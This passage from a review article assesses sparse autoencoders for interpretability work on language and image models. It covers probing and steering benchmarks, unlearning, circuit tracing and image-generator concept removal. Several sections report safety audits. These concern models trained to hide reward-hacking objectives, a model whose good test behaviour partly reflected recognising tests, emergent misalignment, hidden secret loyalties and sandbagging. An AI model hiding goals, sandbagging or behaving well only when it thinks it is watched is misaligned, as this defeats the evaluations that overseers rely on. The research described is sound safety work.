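The two SAE rows show that much of the poor detection came from bad descriptions. If a latent's description is wrong or too vague, the latent can't match examples written to fit it. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, still slightly below the linear probe and barely above a classifier that counts words. They acknowledge that the SAEs' poor performance is partly due to the descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

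The latents chosen with labelled examples were better at detection but slightly worse at steering than the others. The linear probe beat SAEs on detection and was among the best detectors, but steering with its direction worked even less well than steering with an SAE latent.

Prompting had a larger lead over SAEs on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE scores hardly changed. Two small models from 2024 are not enough to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect SAEs to catch up as models get better at following instructions.

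### Choosing latents by what they do

Researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but steering depends on what the model writes when someone turns the latent up. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the two often differ. One latent in their study was active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no useful effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though finishing the phrase "primary school". Another latent made the model write about hair, but the words that activated it were not words for hair.

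They measured the second kind of behaviour with an output score. They first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would favour if it went straight to the model's output layer. Then they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the latent sharply. For the listed token that the model now ranked highest, they calculated

P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the latent raised minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, r / V is almost zero, so the score is close to the token's probability. The hair latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. The calculation needs no labelled examples.

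In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in the first half of the layers mostly matched the tokens that activated them and had output scores near zero. High output scores were common only in the last third. Few latents both matched their activating tokens and had high output scores, which helps explain why the latents that AxBench chose for detection were poor at steering.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The other methods' scores in this table are those Wu and colleagues published.

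| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter produced only part of the nearly threefold improvement they report. Their rerun used a different sample of instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and the SAE scores rose before any filtering. At layer 31, that initial rise accounts for three-quarters of the gain. Compared with the unfiltered scores from the same rerun, the filtered scores were about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The baselines might also have scored higher under the new conditions.

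The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. If the latent for the concept a developer wants to steer towards has a low score, the developer can't just use a different concept. The result is good evidence that some latents steer well and can be found with little compute, but weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept the developer needs.

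In a May 2026 retest, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen addressed one of these problems by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in other posts. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and steered Gemma 2 9B with each of those latents.

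Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering at 11 sites, and at several of them the average score was about level with the one Wu and colleagues had published for LoRA. The new set-up doesn't explain this, because 100 randomly chosen latents with their old descriptions scored about as badly as they had in AxBench. SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on whether the concept appeared in the response, but their overall scores remained lower because steering also tends to damage the rest of the response. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

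The comparison with LoRA is inexact because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, not the new tags. The new tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, and LoRA might have too. The method also starts from the latents that best match any tag, while a developer usually starts from a behaviour. It also needs labelled posts, which removes part of the SAE's main attraction, since a developer with labelled data could train a steering vector directly.

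The two papers differ on why latents fail. Arad and colleagues think that what activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it will steer. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output score from their method made only a modest difference, so latents that tracked a topic well usually steered towards it. The two papers may have measured different things. Arad and colleagues looked at whether a latent was active on the same tokens it promoted, but a latent can be active throughout posts about baseball without depending on any one word.

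Work on choosing latents continued through the summer of 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that across several tasks and steering methods, the latents whose activity correlated best with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Other latents whose directions resembled a linear probe's often worked about as well, which suggests that an SAE can split one concept among several latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the closeness of a latent's direction to others in the dictionary to predict how hard the latent would be to steer, without running the model. The rank correlation was at most 0.546 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model from Alibaba, the measure predicted whether a latent could be steered, but not how much steering the responsive ones needed.

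AxBench's claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs no longer holds for every baseline in the steering test. With well-chosen latents, SAEs now score above difference in means and close to some forms of fine-tuning, but prompting remains clearly ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is still a relevant comparison because most people would try prompting first.

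### Removing knowledge, and the regular-expression case

Safety researchers would also like to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest of what it knows. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each. They used the biology questions from WMDP, a question set that serves as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction.

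Farrell and colleagues found that changing a single biology-related latent could make the model fail some of the questions with little effect outside biology. Setting the latent to zero didn't work, so they had to push it to a negative value. This may be because several latents carried the same knowledge. Zeroing one leaves the others in place, while a negative value can counteract them. When the researchers changed several latents at once to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete. The models were small and the SAEs were early ones, but the test is demanding, because a developer who wants to remove all of a subject needs every latent that carries it.

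Preventing one narrow kind of output is an easier task. In a 2024 experiment, Adam Karvonen and others used an SAE to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns used to search text. According to Wu and colleagues, no other method in that comparison offered a better trade-off between suppressing the patterns and preserving the model's other abilities. Kantamneni and colleagues add that labelled data was scarce. This favours an SAE, which can supply a ready-made direction when there are too few examples to learn one. Kantamneni and colleagues count the experiment among a handful of successes on practical tasks, but note that each of these studies covers a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

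### Better reconstruction, better results?

All these tests used the SAEs available at the time, so a better SAE might have done better. Before *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), most designers judged a new SAE by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given L0. To check whether that was a good way to judge SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 of them, covering seven designs and mostly on Gemma 2 2B. They scored these SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing, unlearning, and how well an SAE separates concepts.

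Designs that were better at reconstruction weren't always better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents at the same time, were worse at reconstruction than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. The oldest design, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, was the worst at reconstruction, but its largest and least sparse versions did best when a probe could use only one latent.

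One of the measures tests for absorption, a problem that training for sparsity can cause. Suppose a model represents both "pig" and "mammal". An SAE with a latent for each needs two active latents on the word "pig". Training rewards using fewer, so the SAE can instead learn "pig" and "mammal, except pigs", which needs only one. A person who reads the second latent's top examples will probably label it "mammal" and miss the exception. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. A probe that relies on such a latent will have the same gap, and even a small gap could matter a great deal if the latent is supposed to detect something dangerous.

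Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and auto-interpretation scores but worsened absorption, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Some of the Matryoshka design's other advantages disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may not represent the test concepts well enough for the measures to work.

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, but simpler methods beat them on several of its tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from the SAEBench collection to test whether newer designs would have changed the probing result. These SAEs covered eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka. Probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

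## Did safety groups actually stop using sparse autoencoders?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all published work that used SAEs after March 2025. Google DeepMind's team gave up most of its research on improving SAEs, but kept using them and released a new, much larger set. Anthropic made them one of several tools for inspecting its models before release. Researchers' expectations of SAEs fell more sharply than their use of them, particularly after audits in which investigators could choose between SAEs and other tools.

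### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, nine months after deprioritising SAE research, Google DeepMind's team published SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family of open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the collection as, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

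The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, lists SAEs for three places in every layer of five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and the largest have a million. Each SAE has a version for the base model and one for the chat model. The team made the chat versions by fine-tuning the base versions on Gemma's own answers to users, which avoids the mismatch it had worried about in the harmful-prompt experiment. It also used the Matryoshka design to reduce absorption, and a penalty on very frequent latents similar to the one in its March post.

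McDougall and colleagues say they released the suite because of a surge in outside work using SAEs to study how models work inside and to trace the steps behind complex behaviour. Google DeepMind hoped that other researchers would use it to investigate jailbreaks, invented facts and flattery. The team still considered fundamental SAE research a low priority and presented the release as a service to the community, which is consistent with its decision in March. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a full suite costs far more to train than a probe or a steering vector. Few academic groups could therefore make one, but a large company can make it once for everybody.

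Google DeepMind kept SAEs as an option in its own projects for working out what caused a particular behaviour, to be tried after simpler methods.

### Circuit tracing

Much of Gemma Scope 2 consists of transcoders, which researchers use to study how a model gets from one activation to the next. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which takes in an activation and computes something to add to it. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, and each of the transcoder's latents reads from one direction and writes to another.

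If researchers hold fixed how the model moves information between tokens, they can calculate one latent's direct effect on a later one by multiplication. Suppose an early latent has a value of 2 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent reads with weights (1, 0.5). The early latent then adds 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2 to the later one's input. Researchers can calculate many such contributions and use them to draw a graph of the latents that led to an answer.

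Anthropic used this approach, called circuit tracing, in a large set of studies published in 2025. Circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, which let a latent write to several later layers. This helps when a model spreads one concept over several layers. Google DeepMind credits Anthropic's work with the discovery that a model planned ahead without being told to.

The graphs don't require a perfect dictionary. Researchers add an "error" node for whatever the latents fail to reconstruct, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. If an answer depends heavily on that node, the latents have missed something important. Otherwise, the graph may still be a fair account of the answer.

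Switching from sparse autoencoders to circuit tracing hardly counts as abandoning the approach, because circuit tracing uses transcoders, which are closely related. Google DeepMind's team found that transcoders had much the same strengths and weaknesses as sparse autoencoders.

### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic also tried SAEs in a staged safety audit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

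The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal its hidden goal, and analysis of its training data. Unlike the fourth team, they had access to the model's weights and training data. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that they were necessary. Searching the training documents by meaning also worked well, though Google DeepMind's team thought it highly unclear whether such a search would uncover a real hidden goal.

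### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

In September 2025 Anthropic used SAEs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. Its alignment tests included 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Its perfect score might have reflected its ability to recognise tests as much as how it generally behaves.

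Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes how researchers looked for the cause. They ran an SAE on the finished model and on an earlier training snapshot, then ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen. Four of the rising latents stood out on the misconduct tests. The researchers replaced their automatic labels with "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On ordinary documents, latent activity barely changed. The rankings also included many irrelevant latents, such as ones for the colons in a data format.

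The researchers next steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE latents, including those four and one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of short prompts. For one, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." This is the difference-in-means method with one example on each side.

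Steering the model away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, although this effect depended on the test.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
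| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with most directions produced misbehaviour on the honeypots 1–5% of the time or not at all. The researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength. These reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the model. The increase could still have had another cause. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic thought the steering might have damaged its reasoning. A direction could also have represented something about ethics as well as awareness of testing, though neither the prompts nor the latents' top examples suggested this.

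Even the highest rate stayed below that of Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved more than 40% of the time on the research sabotage test. Anthropic concluded that the new model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

Google DeepMind used the case to argue against its earlier investment in SAEs. According to its December post, the best method was a contrastive vector from a single pair of prompts. The team said that in 2024 it would certainly have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

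The evidence for that ranking is thin, because Anthropic did not design the experiment to compare the two methods. The researchers scaled all the SAE latents to the same length but left the contrastive vectors at different lengths, and they tuned the steering strengths by trial and error. With 100 prompts, a difference of three percentage points is only three responses. In a second experiment, an automated auditor drew the model into longer conversations, and the directions that stood out were the "fake or suspicious content" SAE latent and the fictional-versus-real contrastive vector. Steering away from either one increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

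The case is still evidence against SAEs as a steering method. Researchers who knew what they were looking for could write two sentences and get a direction at least competitive with the latents from a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train. The SAE's distinctive contribution was to let researchers compare snapshots without guessing in advance what had changed. But the model's outputs already included statements that it suspected a test, so Anthropic had a strong clue without the SAE.

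The latents explained little of the model's unsteered behaviour. Across 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, their activity only weakly predicted which were misaligned.

### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic used both kinds of direction again on Claude Opus 4.5, its next large model. Commenting on that model's system card in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua notes that Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots. Steering again reduced how often the model mentioned tests, but this time it had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guessed that the new model's good behaviour depended less on the thought that it was being tested. He wanted stronger evidence, because Anthropic had steered only at the middle layer and the model still sometimes mentioned tests.

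By 2026 Anthropic was also using SAEs during training. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. The pipeline used SAE latents for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, awareness of evaluation, and distress. Researchers can name all of these concepts in advance, and the benchmarks suggest that a good linear probe would usually detect such a concept at least as well as an SAE. However, each probe needs labelled examples, while one SAE provides detectors for many concepts at once.

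### OpenAI's persona latents

OpenAI used SAEs to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the activity of SAE latents before and after such training. Several latents that became more active seemed to represent characters with bad intentions, or "misaligned personas". The toxic persona latent controlled the misalignment most strongly, and the researchers could use its activity to predict whether a model would become misaligned. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

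Here the SAE suggested an explanation for a failure that had puzzled researchers. They could have made a steering vector for a toxic character from a pair of prompts, but only after someone thought to look for one. The study is among the better examples of discovery with SAEs, though it doesn't show that other ways of comparing the two models would have missed the explanation.

### Audits that compared SAEs with other tools

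The most direct comparison on a discovery task came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that included several Anthropic researchers. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing a model that behaved like that. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

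The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They repeated each investigation 16 times.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. The three best tools did not need access to activations. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts, fed them to the suspect model in an unusual way, and gave the investigator all the results. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the suspect model continued ordinary text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of its answer.

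SAEs helped little on any type of model. The investigator received the latents that were most active in the suspect's responses to 50 general prompts, after another language model had filtered out the incoherent ones. The best tools that used activations were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and steering vectors made from prompts that drew out confessions.

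SAEs helped uncover a bias against AI regulation hidden in some of the models, but some other tools worked better. On one version, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that needed no activations.

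In another case, the investigator used informative latents poorly. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the specific way the model cheated.

Some of the poor result may therefore be due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger investigators to use such tools better. The SAE tool also covered only 50 general prompts, while the best tools could generate prompts to follow up the investigator's suspicions. The fixed prompts cannot fully explain the result, though, because the activation oracles used a similar set and did better.

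Later work on one of the other tools shows that a tool's design can greatly affect its results. In *AuditBench*, a vector meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a better honesty vector and applies it differently. It reports a success rate of about 83–91%, compared with about 35–39% for the old vector, but only on the models trained with invented documents. A better SAE tool might improve results too, but until somebody builds one, the comparison favours the other tools.

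In a different kind of audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The team skipped SAEs because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. The researchers later examined two of the models with SAEs and found some latents that might have been clues, including ones for programming errors, hedging and refusal. One latent's activity weakly tracked how much a model was sandbagging. The researchers remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the team at the time.

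### What researchers used instead

No single method replaced SAEs. Researchers usually use linear probes instead to detect a concept they can name, and prompts or steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. The newest alternative is the activation oracle, which researchers can use for discovery because they can ask it open questions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles to accept activations along with text. The researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens in it and adds an activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

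h′ = h + ||h|| × v / ||v||

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the other model, and the double bars stand for length. The formula scales v to the length of h, then adds it to h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), then the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text, and guessing the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

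The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one game, a model gave hints about a word it would never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. Another model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. On that task, the oracle also beat SAE-based methods, which had been the best activation-based tools. Across four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or exceeded every earlier activation-based method, though a prompt-only method did better on one task.

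Oracles are also convenient. Training one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on a single high-end processor, and researchers could then use it to question fine-tuned versions of the model without retraining the oracle. But an oracle is a language model whose answers may be wrong, and it doesn't give researchers a list of parts they can check. Google DeepMind's researchers were soon dissatisfied with this method too. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use".

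### Disagreement among safety researchers

Some critics would have gone further than Google DeepMind did. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that neural networks are too complex to explain by breaking them into small parts. They thought the field had produced too few practical results for the effort spent, and preferred methods that start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations. Better SAEs would not resolve their objection, because it applies to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

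Nanda considers SAEs overrated but still useful for discovery. Garriga-Alonso thinks the excitement of 2024 was a bubble, but that giving up on SAEs is an overcorrection. SAEs never helped his own research, which was on networks small enough to analyse by hand. He accepts that they explain only about 80% of the variance and that many latents make no sense, but argues that fully understanding a language model requires finding the concepts it uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Among other improvements, he suggests using earlier tokens to help choose which latents should be active, or training that choice by reinforcement learning. These are still research ideas, so his optimism depends on progress that others no longer expect soon.

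Garriga-Alonso also describes a more complete departure from SAEs than Google DeepMind's. Lee Sharkey's group gave up on them because of its theoretical views about what concepts in a language model are. The group still aimed to take a model apart completely, but switched to decomposing its weights, the fixed numbers that determine its computations, instead of its activations. Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim but kept using SAEs for some jobs.

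A commenter on Google DeepMind's December post worried about losing that ambition. He argued that choosing projects by their expected benefit within ten years steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity that leads to important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, more practical steps. Benchmark results can't settle this dispute, because the first commenter cares about a kind of understanding that might not improve any benchmark for years.

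Some safety researchers cut back on SAEs, but the field did not abandon them. Of the three large companies, only Google DeepMind announced a retreat, and it pulled back from improving SAEs while continuing to supply them to others. Anthropic kept using them to audit its most capable models, which suggests it thought they worked. Most of these researchers did stop assuming that an SAE should be the first tool to try, and by 2026 they had evidence from audits and probing to support that change.

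## What have vision researchers done with them?

Vision researchers have used SAEs to find biases in image collections, to steer image models, and to stop image generators from drawing particular objects or styles. They were still publishing new methods and SAE designs in the summer of 2026. In most of these studies the SAE did better than the methods the researchers chose for comparison. But those methods were seldom the linear probes and simple steering vectors that had done so well on language models.

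### From image patches to latents

An SAE works on an image model much as it does on a language model. Many image models split a picture into a grid of square patches. At every layer, they compute one activation vector for each patch and usually one for the whole image. Researchers train an SAE on the patch vectors, the whole-image vectors or both, then name each latent based on the images that activate it most.

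Most of the work described here uses one of three models. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so researchers can compare its vector for an image with its vector for a piece of text. DINOv2 learned from images without captions. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, so it produces a new set of activations every time.

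In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their version of CLIP divides each picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. A latent's values on the patches give a rough map of where a concept appears, and their average over all 256 patches is its value for the whole image. To name a latent, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, the pictures on which the latent was most active, with the relevant regions marked, and had it write a short description.

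### Finding biases in image collections

Image collections often show an object mostly in one setting. About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show them on beaches and only 15% underwater, so a model trained on these pictures may fail to recognise a turtle anywhere else. Choi and Lim designed ConceptScope to find such patterns automatically.

They first separate the concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. For each latent and class, they compare CLIP's confidence in the class on the whole image, on the image with the latent's region hidden, and on that region alone:

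N = average of P(whole image) / P(region hidden)

S = average of P(region alone) / P(whole image)

A = (N + S) / 2

P is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the class name. Suppose a turtle picture scores 0.30, hiding the shell lowers the score to 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27. Then N is 1.5, S is 0.9 and A is 1.2. If hiding the sand leaves the score at 0.30 and the sand alone scores 0.12, A for the sand is 0.7. Concepts with an A well above the class average count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. A context concept counts as a bias if it's much more active in the class than the other context concepts.

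Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with three specialised methods that train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes. Each class in the training data had its own typical setting, and each method had to pick out ten test images that contained a given setting. On two easier collections, ConceptScope and two of the other methods were right every time. On the harder NICO++ collection, ConceptScope was right about 73–74% of the time, compared with 60–67% for the best alternative.

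ConceptScope also revealed biases that nobody had labelled. Necklaces in ImageNet often appear on mannequins, and pictures of bridegrooms tend to have East Asian settings. Such biases affect how well models work. Choi and Lim sorted test images by how strongly they showed a class's defining concepts and its biases, then ran 34 image models on them. The models tended to be most accurate on images that showed both strongly and least accurate on those that showed both weakly.

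ConceptScope's results are better evidence for this use of SAEs than Google DeepMind's question-mark latent, because ConceptScope beat methods built for the same job. But the results don't show how much the SAE contributed, because ConceptScope also relies on CLIP and on hiding parts of images, and the main tests did not include a version that replaced the SAE with a simpler decomposition of CLIP's activations, such as clusters.

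The evidence that latents are good detectors is weaker. Choi and Lim tested them on six labelled image collections, covering subjects from textures to facial expressions. For each concept, they picked the latent that best matched it in the training images and scored that latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that contain the concept) and recall (the share of images with the concept that the latent flags). The latents averaged 0.72. Two captioning models, combined with a language model that judged whether each caption implied the concept, averaged 0.58 and 0.43.

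The caption models had no labelled examples to learn from, while Choi and Lim used labels to choose each latent and its threshold. With the same labels they could have trained a linear probe on CLIP's activations, but their main comparison doesn't include one. On language models, single latents usually failed to beat linear probes.

### Steering CLIP

CLIP matches images to text rather than generating either, so steering it means changing those matches. Raising a latent can move an image's vector closer to some captions and further from others. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues (2025) proposed measures of how strongly changing a latent alters the model's outputs and how many concepts the latents cover. These measures help researchers find latents worth steering, but they can't show on their own that a latent steers better than a vector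 made from labelled images.

### Removing concepts from image generators

Several groups have used SAEs to stop image generators from producing unwanted content, such as pornography or imitations of an artist's style. Retraining a generator without the unwanted images is expensive, so most earlier methods fine-tune it. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) instead inserted an SAE into Stable Diffusion and left the generator's weights unchanged. They trained one SAE for objects and another for styles, using activations from all 50 steps of image generation for 81,600 prompts.

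To find the latents for a concept, they scored each one by

score = m₁ / M₁ − m₀ / M₀

where m₁ is the latent's average activity on images with the concept, M₁ is the total for all latents on those images, and m₀ and M₀ are the same quantities for images without it. If a latent accounts for 2% of all activity on cartoons and 0.1% on other images, its score is 0.019. Dividing by the totals keeps latents that are active on everything from scoring highly. When one of the chosen latents is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies its value by a negative number. It then decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's ordinary errors don't damage the picture.

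Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. Classifiers measure how often the unwanted concept is absent, how often the generator still produces other concepts of the same kind, and how often it still produces concepts of the other kind. The "average" columns below give the mean of these three percentages for five of the ten methods. The scores for the other methods come from the benchmark's creators.

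| Method | Style removed | Style average | Object removed | Object average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.76% | 97.85% | 84.23% | 83.69% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 91.17% | 92.15% | 64.05% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.57% | 86.91% | 94.28% |
| SPM | 60.94% | 79.22% | 71.25% | 81.23% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 68.78% | 94.31% | 56.11% |

SAeUron had the best average for styles by a clear margin. Its average for objects was second, more than ten points behind SalUn, a fine-tuning method. It ranked fifth of the ten on object removal alone, and the classifier still recognised the unwanted object in about one image in six. UCE removed objects most often, but it also stopped the generator from producing most of the other objects and styles.

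SAeUron also needed less memory than SalUn (2.8 GB compared with 30.8 GB), and the same SAE can remove several concepts at once. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, the other methods increasingly damaged the rest of the generator's abilities, while SAeUron did little harm. It was also much better at keeping a concept out when the prompt included a few extra words that a computer had chosen to bring the concept back. However, generation takes about 10% longer with SAeUron. A later version of the paper, *Interpretable Concept Unlearning in Diffusion Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), adds a test on prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and reports that the method effectively eliminates nudity.

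These results look much better than those of Farrell and colleagues, whose SAEs did no better than fine-tuning at removing biology knowledge from language models. Removing a style may be an easier task, closer to filtering out a fixed pattern. Cywiński and Deja also trained their SAEs on prompts that named the benchmark's objects and styles. SAeUron worked on some concepts missing from those prompts, but less accurately.

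The nine competing methods don't include the simple steering vector that beat SAE latents in the original AxBench test. Cywiński and Deja could have made one by difference in means from the prompts they used to choose their latents, 20 for each style and 80 for each object. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that an SAE can compete with fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the SAE was necessary.

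Other researchers kept developing the idea. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports large gains over its own baselines. *SAEmnesia* (September 2025) trains the SAE with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (May 2026) adds a training term that pushes different concepts towards different patterns of latents. Using labels this way may give cleaner latents, but it loses the advantage of training without labels.

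The most serious challenge to this work is *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, June 2026), which tested whether latents are suitable for erasing and steering objects. The latents reliably detected concepts and located them in the image. But changing the latents often produced activations unlike any the generator normally has, and the resulting images had severe visual flaws. Cassano concluded that SAEs are powerful tools for analysing image generators but have important limits as a way to change them.

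SAeUron's high scores don't necessarily contradict this. The UnlearnCanvas percentages depend on whether a classifier recognises what is in a picture, which it can often do even when the picture is badly flawed. But SAeUron scored about as well as SalUn on a separate measure of image quality, so the damage may depend on the concept and on how researchers change the latents. Multiplying a latent by a negative number is drastic because it gives the decoder values that would have been very rare in training. Jørgensen and Hansen's "controlled damage" is a similar problem in language models.

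### Different SAEs find different concepts

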